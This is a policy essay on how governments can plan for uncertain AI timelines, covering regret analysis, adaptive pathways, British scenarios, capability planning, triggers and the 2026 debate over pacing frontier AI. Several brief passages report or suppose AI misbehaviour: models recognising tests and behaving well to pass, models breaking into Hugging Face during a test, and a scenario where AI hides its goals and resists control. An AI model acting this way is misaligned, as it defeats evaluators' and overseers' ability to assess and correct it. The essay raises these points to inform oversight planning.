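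A government can instead look for a plan that does acceptably well in many futures, even if it isn't the best plan for any of them. Engineers design bridges this way, for a wide range of storms and earthquakes and not just for average weather. The drawback is that such a plan will usually do worse in the most likely future than a plan made only for that future. A government should accept this drawback unless it is very sure of the date, and forecasts of AI have changed too much for it to be that sure.

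### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, set out a method for finding such plans with computers. They designed it for what they call deep uncertainty, where people may disagree about probabilities, how the parts of a problem affect each other, or which outcomes are better. AI has all of these difficulties. For example, economists disagree about how better software leads to lost jobs, and people differ on whether misuse of AI is worse than a few companies controlling it.

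The method has five steps:

1. People with different views list the actions they could take, the things they cannot control, the outcomes they care about, and how they think all of these are connected.
2. A computer turns the list into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each of which combines one plan with one possible future.
3. Analysts calculate how each plan does in each future and look for one that is rarely far behind the best.
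4. The computer searches for futures in which that plan fails badly.
5. The analysts improve the plan and repeat the search. At the end they have a plan and a list of the futures it does not cover, which the decision-makers must knowingly accept.

The measure used in the third step is called regret:

regret = loss under the plan − smallest loss that any plan could have achieved in the same future

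Lempert and his co-authors tried the method on the question of how rich and poor countries can keep growing over a century without ruining the environment. They varied the speed of economic growth, the rate at which pollution per unit of output falls, and many other factors. They judged the results by four standards, which gave different weight to the environment and to poorer countries.

They began with 16 fixed plans, ranging from no action to a crash effort. Each failed badly by at least one standard in a wide range of futures. Mild plans did too little where the danger was serious, and aggressive ones wasted money where the problem would have gone away without them. A plan that set a pollution target and adjusted policy every year to meet it did better. But in some futures the computer search found, cutting pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, and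 the plan wrecked their economies.

Lempert and colleagues then added a "safety valve" that relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost passed 1% of a region's economic output. The new plan did well in most futures, but they still found one in which people were so vulnerable to pollution that relaxing the target led to epidemics.

Plans that could change did better than fixed ones, and a limit on costs improved them further. This finding comes from one simple model, and Lempert and colleagues did not offer it as environmental advice. RAND has since used the method for narrower problems. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies it to the mix of munitions a military should hold. AI is much harder to model. Nobody has a trustworthy simulation of how it affects jobs, weapons and politics, so testing AI policies in a million simulated futures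 would mostly test the programmers' guesses. Officials can still follow the steps on paper, and the most useful step is probably searching for a future in which their favourite plan fails.

### Waiting, acting in stages or doing everything now

The table below illustrates regret for a government that can wait, take every measure now, or act in stages. A staged plan starts some measures now and delays the others until a trigger, an observable event agreed beforehand, shows that advanced AI is getting close. The losses are illustrative and include both the harm from AI and the cost of preparing. Regret is in brackets.

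| Plan | AI comes soon | AI comes in the mid-term | AI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (80) | 40 (25) | 0 (0) | 80 |
| Staged measures with triggers | 40 (20) | 15 (0) | 5 (5) | 20 |
| Everything now | 20 (0) | 20 (5) | 30 (30) | 30 |

The staged plan is the best choice only if AI comes in the mid-term, but it is never more than 20 behind the best plan. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would choose it.

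That result depends on the trigger. If it fires late, the staged plan's loss from an early arrival rises, and once that loss passes 50, doing everything now has the smaller maximum regret. Suppose a missed trigger leaves the country as badly off as if it had waited. The average loss from an early arrival then reaches 50 when the trigger fails one time in six:

5/6 × 40 + 1/6 × 100 = 50

Lempert and colleagues suggest asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. If the government wanted the lowest average loss, waiting would be best only if the chance of a late arrival were above 83%. Doing everything now would be best only if the chance of an early arrival were above 43%, with the remaining probability split equally between mid-term and late. Forecasters with quite different dates could therefore agree on the staged plan.

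Regret also has known faults, including that its ranking can depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose an adviser proposes an emergency programme with losses of 5, 60 and 90. Its largest regret is 90, so the government would reject it. But with the programme as an option, the smallest possible loss in an early arrival falls from 20 to 5, which raises the staged plan's largest regret from 20 to 35. Doing everything now still has a largest regret of 30, so it now ranks first, even though neither plan has changed.

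A single extreme figure can also decide the result, and people who know this can exaggerate the losses they fear. Lempert and colleagues try to limit these problems by looking at regret across many futures and by several people's standards, rather than only in the worst case. A regret table is most useful for showing what a plan depends on. The plan here depends on a trigger that works at least five times in six.

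### Adaptive pathways

Haasnoot and her co-authors developed their method for Dutch water managers, who have to protect the Rhine delta without knowing how fast the sea will rise. The method estimates how long each possible action will keep meeting its objective. An action's "adaptation tipping point" is the set of conditions under which it stops meeting that objective, and its "sell-by date" is when those conditions arrive, which differs between scenarios.

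A planner can draw the possible actions as lines on a chart like a metro map, with time running from left to right. Where a line ends, the planner has to switch to another action. In one example, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then meet the targets for a century in every scenario. Action B would last only about five years. Action C would last a century in most scenarios but fail in one. The map shows nine routes, and a scorecard beside it compares their costs and side effects. If C were much cheaper than A or D, a government could reasonably start with C, as long as it watched for the scenario in which C fails and did nothing that would rule out A or D.

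The map shows which actions can follow which. For the plan itself, Haasnoot and colleagues draw on an older approach called Adaptive Policymaking. Its five steps could apply to a government that wants to find dangerous AI models before they harm anyone:

1. Describe the present situation and the objective.
2. Choose a basic plan, such as testing models shortly before release with the companies' agreement.
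3. Protect the plan against foreseeable problems, for instance by training the government's own testers in case a company stops cooperating.
4. Choose signposts, the facts to watch, and triggers, the values at which something must happen. A signpost could be the number of serious incidents caused by unreleased models, with a trigger at one.
5. Decide in advance how to respond to a trigger, from small corrections to a complete rethink.

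By this reasoning, testing before release became outdated in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A trigger like the one in step 4 would have required the American government to review its voluntary framework that summer, because the framework gives officials access to models only shortly before release.

Conditions can also change for the better, at what Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) call "opportunity tipping points" in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*. For AI, one might come when a reliable way to verify what chips are doing makes a treaty practical.

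The method suits rising seas better than AI. Haasnoot and colleagues say that planners need only a rough date for a tipping point, such as one expected in about 50 years, with a range of 40 to 60. That much notice leaves time to build almost any sea defence. AI is also harder to measure reliably than sea level, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

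Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge it is hard to prove that any planning method works, because nobody can run the same country twice with different plans. The case for adaptive pathways therefore rests on reasoning, simulations and practical use, including in a flood plan for London's Thames Estuary, rather than on a record of better outcomes.

### Britain's five scenarios

Each of these methods needs a varied set of futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers British officials five.

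| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Jobs | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses mostly in junior and routine roles | Defenders mostly keep up with attackers |
| Open Frontier | The same, with open models close to the best | Considerable losses | Attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new roles | International standards prevent most severe harm |
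| Transformation Economy | The same | Large losses among office workers | Systems are generally safe |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | AI systems hide their goals and resist control |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same score for AI capability, yet defenders cope in one and struggle in the other. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a capability score but differ greatly in how many people lose their jobs. So even with a perfect forecast of AI capability, a security agency or a welfare ministry would still be uncertain about much of what it needs to plan for.

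For the first edition in 2023, officials and more than 70 experts chose five important uncertainties and described two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the combinations that made no sense, and the experts chose five of the remaining 13. The new edition treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and rewrites all the scenarios.

The scenarios assume no action by the British government, so officials can add a policy and ask how it would perform in each. A team working on unemployment benefits might find that people in Slow Burn mainly need help getting their first jobs. In Transformation Economy, claims would rise sharply while much of the profit that could pay for them went abroad. The Government Office for Science wants departments to use the same five futures so that their plans fit together. The office doesn't say how likely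 each future is, which stops officials from preparing only for the most likely one but also leaves them without guidance on how much to spend on each.

The range of futures already looks too narrow. Even in Take-Off, AI does not outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks until 2029, whereas the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that it will at least match them before 2028. At the other end, AI in Slow Burn still struggles to produce new insights in 2030, but OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture within four months of the scenarios' publication. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) included a future called "AI Disappoints", but in the new edition even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

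Lempert and colleagues consider a lack of variety the most serious weakness a set of scenarios can have. They would rather include a few impossible futures, which analysts can remove later, than leave out one that matters. On that advice, Britain should add two scenarios to its set, one in which take-off comes in 2027 and one in which progress stops.

### Planning for capabilities instead of events

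Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do in an emergency, whatever the cause. Paul Davis wrote what is usually considered its founding text, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning* (2002), at RAND for the US Department of Defense. The department had recently adopted the idea because it could no longer predict which enemy it would have to fight. Planners collect varied scenarios, list what each would require, compare that with what they have, and decide which gaps to fill with a limited budget.

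Mengesha and colleagues tried this for AI emergencies in August 2026. They considered four kinds of danger: loss of control, concentrated power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid listing only disasters they already had in mind, they chose three yes-or-no questions for each kind. For loss of control, they asked whether access to the AI is concentrated or widely spread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Three questions give eight combinations of answers for each kind of danger, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each combination. This produced just under 30 scenarios.

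They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model that is already in use, and listed 65 of them. To rate a capability in a scenario, they first asked three questions with yes-or-no answers:

- Does the scenario call for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then scored from 1 to 3 how much the capability would help and how much harm or cost its use would cause. They did not combine the answers into one total, so a government can apply whichever rule fits its priorities.

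| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps, and costs only money and effort |
| No substitute | helps, and nothing else could replace it |
| Worst case | has no substitute in a scenario that threatens human existence |

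Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government could start on these before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, under which mobilising institutions changed the course of the crisis in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. Coordination is useful almost everywhere but seldom ends an emergency by itself, so a government that built only these capabilities could be left unable to contain a deployed model.

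Loss of control was the most demanding danger, with up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities indispensable in a single scenario. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, it would have all 12 ready only about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). The team also measured the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise, which was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentrated power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks.

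These numbers are tentative, because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Rating all 65 would require five answers for each of about 1,800 combinations of capability and scenario. Because every scenario counts equally, the capabilities needed in one type of scenario will also look more important if the collection contains many scenarios of that type.

The pilot's "no-regret" label is also easy to misread, because it means only that a capability would help in many crises. The team did not assess whether the capability would be worth paying for if no crisis came. Most of the scenarios fit a world like Take-Off much better than one like Slow Burn, so someone who expects Slow Burn could accept every rating and still decline to buy most of the capabilities. The case for naming a lead agency is much stronger, because that costs very little.

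### What makes a good trigger?

Mengesha and colleagues' method covers what a government should be able to do, but not when to pay for it. They acknowledge this limitation, and a staged plan cannot work without that timing.

Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on "trip wires" that would automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, yet policy "did not change dramatically" after any single milestone. They explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their importance once AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. The warning is sound, but the history is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because governments had not promised to act when a model passed a bar exam. Their inaction does not show that they would ignore a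 trigger they had agreed to.

Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reviewing a plan, and their examples show how much the wording matters. One is AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own. Claude's 11-day rewrite of a very large program might seem to qualify, but an engineer supervised it, and officials could argue for months about whether the model had worked on its own. The other example is AI automating more than half of AI research, which only the companies have the data to judge.

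Unemployment benefits that lengthen when claims rise have a much better trigger, because a statistical office regularly publishes the number of claims and the law specifies what happens next. An AI trigger could copy this by naming the test, the score, the body that runs the test, and the official who must act within a set number of days. The trigger should also match the risk it addresses. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to depend on what models can do in tests before release, and help for workers to depend on changes in jobs and wages.

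Any trigger will sometimes be wrong. In the regret table, missing an early arrival raises the staged plan's regret by 60 (from 40 to 100). Taking every measure because of a false alarm raises it by 25 if AI comes late (from 5 to 30). If those were the only two possibilities, the government should act once it thought an early arrival was about 29% likely (25 / (25 + 60)). But Mengesha points out that false alarms also erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, so they do more harm than the table shows. One solution is to use a sensitive trigger for cheap steps, such as calling an urgent review, and to require stronger evidence for costly ones.

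Triggers also go out of date. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath, a mathematics test, among those on which AI was still well below expert level. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of its hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and the test could no longer distinguish the best models. Somebody has to keep replacing such tests. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* describes this as a matter of deciding who should monitor what, when and for whom, which governments can easily leave undecided once they have published a plan. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, monitoring shrinks to occasional check-ins that give no early warning.

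A staged plan can also be an excuse. Lempert and colleagues note that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices or leave them to someone else. If the later stages have no budget or legal authority, the government is just waiting.

Mengesha proposes a public registry to make this harder. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would register in advance what they would do in a given scenario, what would make them start, and what resources they had set aside. Some might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. Companies would probably resist this as they resist precise thresholds, but even a registry without bonds would let each of them see what the others expected it to do.

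Finally, a trigger has to fire early enough for the measure to be ready. If an ability doubles at a steady rate, the right level for the trigger is

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose that a government wants a measure in place by the time AI can complete software projects that take a person 80 hours, or two working weeks, and that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months.

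| Lead time of the measure | Doublings | Task length at which to start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 40 hours |
| 1 year | 3 | 10 hours |
| 2 years | 6 | 75 minutes |
| 4 years | 12 | about 1 minute |

The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimates that the best models could complete, around 50% of the time, tasks that take people about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. On these assumptions, the trigger for a measure that takes one year had been met by February 2026, and the trigger for one that takes four years had been met before March 2024. Such triggers are useful for measures that take a few months, but governments have to decide on slower ones without waiting for a trigger.

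## Which preparations make sense on any timeline, and which only on a short one?

Some measures take so long to put in place that governments have to decide on them without waiting for a trigger. Governments can sort proposals by asking how worthwhile each would be if advanced AI came in 2045 instead of 2028. Some would still be worthwhile. Others are easy to prepare but burdensome to use, so a government can prepare them and hold them in reserve. A few are a heavy burden every year they are in force, and they make sense mainly to someone who thinks advanced AI is near.

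| Group | Measures | Likely cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start on any timeline | Technical staff, independent testing, incident reporting, named crisis leads | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year for a large country | Weeks to name a lead; about a year for the rest |
| Prepare now, use on a trigger | Draft emergency powers, treaty texts, income support | Little for drafting; billions for payment systems; far more once in use | Months for drafting; years for payment systems |
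| Use mainly if advanced AI is near | Approval before release, pacing, a halt | Delayed products and benefits for as long as the measure lasts | Days for a voluntary step; a year or more for a law; probably longer for a treaty |

### Where RAND's division is open to dispute

Sarma and colleagues sort policies into two categories. "Robust-across-scenarios" investments are worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different kind of technology. They include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. "Timeline-contingent" strategies make sense only under particular assumptions about when transformative AI will arrive. Examples are strict near-term safety requirements, which suit an early arrival, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which suits a later one.

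Income support belongs in a third group of measures to prepare now and use later. Building the payment systems makes sense on any timeline, but the amount a government pays out should depend on events.

Sarma and colleagues also say that support for AI research, infrastructure and talent should continue regardless of timelines. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's latest dates would say this policy depends on timelines more than any other, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Training more computer scientists is useful whether timelines are short or long, but subsidies for ever larger training runs are much harder to defend as a policy for both.

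Safety requirements are the hardest to classify, because a dangerous ability can arrive long before advanced AI does. A rule that covers only models capable of serious cyberattacks burdens no one until such models exist, and OpenAI concluded in August that it might already have one. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2045 could therefore support requiring government approval for those models today. The case for licensing every powerful model because of what its successors might do depends much more on a short timeline. Only this broader form of approval before release belongs in the third group.

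### Measures for any timeline

Technical staff, tests, incident reports and crisis leads work together. Staff who understand AI can test a model without relying on its developer's account of it. Incident reports reveal problems that the tests missed, and a named crisis lead is responsible for acting on them. If advanced AI takes decades to arrive, the same people can still investigate fraud, check software that hospitals want to buy and advise on ordinary cyberattacks. RAND calls such steps "no regret" investments, meaning that societies would benefit from them even if no new danger appeared.

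An office of 145 people, the size of the EU's AI Office, would cost about $36 million a year at an average of $250,000 each. Testing also needs computing power, and Britain spends £100 million a year on its AI Security Institute. In April 2023, Britain announced the taskforce that became the institute, and it published the first test results in May 2024, so a new office would probably need about a year to produce results. In case advanced AI comes very soon, Sarma and colleagues advise starting with the steps governments can take quickly. By that standard, naming a crisis lead comes first, because a minister could do it this month.

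International contacts can also improve quickly. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A hotline is useful to both countries even if they disagree about everything else in AI policy, but it needs competent staff.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would add AI tools that help officials reason, negotiate and make decisions, and they want governments to remove rules that needlessly block their use. Better analysis would be welcome on any timeline. But the tools would also make governments more dependent on the companies they are supposed to oversee, so an agency should be able to switch suppliers or work without the tools.

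The most serious objection to independent testing is that it can create false confidence. A dangerous model could recognise that it is being tested, behave well, and receive an official pass. Testers can reduce this risk by examining models during training, publishing what their tests cannot detect, and treating a pass as provisional. The law should also hold companies responsible for harm even if their models have passed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses Amodei's argument that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability.

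### What the two camps agree on

Support for these measures extends across the main dispute about timelines. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop where people from both sides tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years. They were surprised when they failed. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought together Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* with Narayanan and Kapoor. The result, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in November 2025 and lists 11 points of agreement. Several concern what governments and companies should do:

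- Nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should evaluate models both during training and at the end of it.
- Employees who report dangers, and outside researchers who look for them, need better legal protection.
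- Governments should build enough expertise to follow AI and to coordinate defences that AI companies cannot provide themselves.
- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, and information about new capabilities and safety incidents should reach the public quickly.

They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with people's values and expectations. People should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and avoid giving it enough power to cause a catastrophe.

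Their forecasts have held up less well than their policies. In November 2025 all five thought that "strong AGI", able to do virtually everything people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also expected that AI still couldn't discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture less than a year later, and Lifland and Kokotajlo have since moved their dates much earlier. None of the policies on the list depended on the old dates, so there is no reason to withdraw them.

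The five people agreed on principles without having to agree on budgets, penalties or which agency should be in charge. Asterisk also records a disagreement that explains much of the later argument about pacing. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes superhuman, so they want people to solve alignment first. Narayanan and Kapoor think those other controls will help manage AI's effects, and that AI's need for real-world feedback will limit how fast it improves. People who hold the first view therefore need to find extra time, which those who hold the second expect to have anyway.

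### Measures to prepare now and use later

Emergency powers, treaties and income support all take a long time to draft, debate and build, but that work costs comparatively little. A government that does it early can wait for evidence before paying for the expensive part.

Drafting in advance also improves the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban Missile Crisis negotiations and later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Officials facing an AI crisis might have even less time, so it would help them to have done some of the thinking beforehand.

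*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a complete draft treaty with detailed commentary. A foreign ministry could revise the draft for the cost of a few lawyers' salaries, without supporting the halt it describes. Work on the draft can therefore make sense now, even though the halt itself makes sense mainly on a short timeline.

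A draft of emergency powers should specify what ministers may do, who decides, what evidence they need, how a company can appeal and when an order expires. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a dangerous model, but under "a well-defined administrative process". The American government acted without published rules of this kind when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

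Income support costs the most to prepare because of the payment systems it needs. In 2021 Congress set aside $2 billion to improve the unemployment systems that had struggled during the pandemic, but later took back half. The full $2 billion was at most about 2% of what auditors estimate those programmes lost to fraud.

People who distrust governments have a strong objection, which is that officials tend to use the powers they have. A law written for an escaped AI system could be misused to punish a company or shut down a website. But governments without a prepared power usually improvise one, and the export controls used in June had even fewer safeguards designed for AI. Making the power expire automatically and requiring a court's approval after a few days would reduce the risk of misuse without delaying the first response.

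Plans also go out of date as staff leave and phone numbers change. A treaty drafted in 2026 may refer to computer chips that nobody uses in 2035. Somebody has to update and rehearse these plans every year, and this work is dull and easy for politicians to cut.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop frontier AI or use it to build its successors. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could develop these tools now and use them later to slow AI development.

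In September, Amodei asked for a slowdown. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Sam Altman agreed within hours, and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September.

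In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous models. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.

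Amodei explains that AI already helps with AI research in harmless ways, such as writing code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, and that model the next one, without anyone understanding the process. A waiting period would give people time to study each model before it helped build another.

Anthropic has started with smaller steps. It promised to wait 14 days with each new frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

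### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the delays each step would cause if companies kept the waiting periods throughout AI's rapid improvement.

| Step | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
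| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run has a much smaller effect. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All of these figures are medians of wide ranges, and the model behind them gave little warning of this autumn's acceleration.

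Whether five months matters depends on the timeline. The table gives the chance that advanced AI arrives before a measure with a one-year lead time is ready. Like the earlier examples, it assumes the same chance of arrival every year.

| Median wait for advanced AI | No delay | Five-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 33% |
| 6 years | 11% | 7% |
| 14 years | 5% | 3% |

The delay cuts the risk by 17 percentage points if the median wait is one year, which is close to the AI Futures Project's forecast, but by only about two points if it is Erdil's 14 years. This is the main reason for grouping pacing with the measures for short timelines.

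Unlike a halt, a waiting period would slow a company's research significantly only if AI is speeding up its own development, which is when the extra time is most valuable. If AI contributes little to AI research, a company loses little by keeping its newest model out of that research for 90 days. Someone who thinks advanced AI is probably far away could therefore accept a waiting period as a precaution and still oppose a halt.

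Some people think Anthropic's proposal is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow to about 85 km/h when it should stop. He optimistically assumes that AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level of ability, in which case the 14-day wait for each generation would add at most 84 days.

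### A pause, a treaty or a prohibition

The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland argues that learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in one country cannot be enough. A pause would provide more time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would want American companies to resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China.

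The deal he prefers appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this "Plan A" as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI, so neither has to worry that the other is cutting corners and racing ahead. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that research on making AI safe continues.

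Even if a treaty delayed superintelligence by ten years, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. If that is even roughly right, income support would be needed despite the delay.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which might take decades. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also calls on governments to act before another "warning shot". Such a ban could leave today's AI in use, but inspectors would have to check large computing centres everywhere to enforce it.

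Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI took a position between Amodei's and a ban. Their memo of 30 November, VandeHei and Allen report, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Lifland doubts that anyone can yet judge such proofs well enough and would rather limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure, but limiting it would also slow harmless research.

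### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, said in September that safety was up to developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). He also pointed out that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down, according to the headline of Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

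Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. He argued that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a big laboratory can spread over one family of models, but that they do not work for the many small custom models businesses use. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he particularly objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. The leading models use roughly 10²⁷, 100 times as many.

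If compliance costs $5 million per model, a company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, while a start-up with $10 million would lose half its revenue. Cost is therefore a good argument against a low threshold, but a much weaker one against a high threshold or a law like California's, which puts its heaviest duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million a year. The problem with lighter rules for smaller models, as VandeHei and Allen note, is that people can download some of these models and remove their safeguards, so a government has to accept either some burden on small developers or some gap in its coverage.

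The fixed-cost argument barely applies to the waiting period, which would restrict only companies that have just built a significantly more capable frontier model. Sacks suspects these same companies of writing rules for their own benefit.

Companies can slow down without permission, as Sacks says, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each done so this year, by weeks. A company that waited alone for years would lose customers, staff and investors to its competitors, so a long delay needs a rule that binds every company.

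### What each side assumes

| Position | About dates | About rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Automated AI research may soon need slowing | Governments can develop the means to do it together |
| Amodei | AI may soon be able to build its own successors | America can afford some delay, but authoritarian states must not get there first |
| Lifland | A Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 | China may accept a deal if America shows that it is serious |
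| Prohibition | Superintelligence could arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe | Major powers will accept inspections, and inspectors will catch cheats |
| Sacks | The fears are exaggerated | Smaller developers are the competition that rules would damage |

By most estimates, the best Chinese models are three to seven months behind the best American ones. If the lead is six months, a five-month delay in the United States alone would use up most of it. Chinese developers might also slow down, since they learn from American models, but that is too uncertain to rely on. Amodei wants to protect the lead with stricter controls on chips, and Mowshowitz agrees that America has time for reasonable precautions. Neither argument would support the United States halting alone for several years.

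There is some evidence that China would talk about AI risks. It has put AI incidents in its national emergency plan, one of its most authoritative journals has published a warning of human extinction from AI, and it is now discussing a hotline. Letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would be a much bigger step.

### Which mistakes would be hard to undo?

The positions all rest on uncertain assumptions, so it matters what happens if those assumptions are wrong. A waiting period is the easiest restriction to reverse, because each wait ends by itself and an agency could shorten the next one. The lasting harm would be any ground American companies lost to foreign ones in the meantime.

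A licensing system is harder to repeal. Officials' jobs would depend on it, and large companies that had paid to comply would have less reason to want it gone. Even after a repeal, some founders who had given up on starting a company because of the rules would not come back. A legislature can limit the damage by making the law expire after, say, three years unless renewed.

A halt is even harder to reverse, though ordering work to resume could be easy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information to inspectors, which can't be undone. The United States would also give up its technological lead. If the agreement collapsed after ten years, companies might have chips that had improved for a decade, and AI progress could then be faster than if there had been no halt.

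A halt would also delay large benefits. Georgieva thinks AI could add half a percentage point a year to global growth. If a halt prevented all of that for ten years, the world economy would be about 5% smaller than it could have been (1.005¹⁰ ≈ 1.05). The real loss on her estimate would be smaller, because people could keep using existing AI. But it would include medical treatments that came too late for some patients.

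Doing nothing can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall a model after its developer has released the weights or a thief has copied them. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Better security at AI companies would therefore help almost everyone in this dispute. Amodei's plan needs it to keep America's lead, and Lifland's needs it to prevent a rival from using stolen work to race ahead during a pause. Security would be worth paying for on a long timeline too, because criminals steal valuable software however fast AI advances.

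Some opportunities also disappear if governments wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse want the data centres and chip factories AI depends on to be spread across democratic countries, so that no single group can control AI. Companies are choosing sites now, and a data centre is expensive to move. Spreading them out makes sense even if advanced AI arrives only in the 2040s, although it may raise costs and make the sites harder to monitor.

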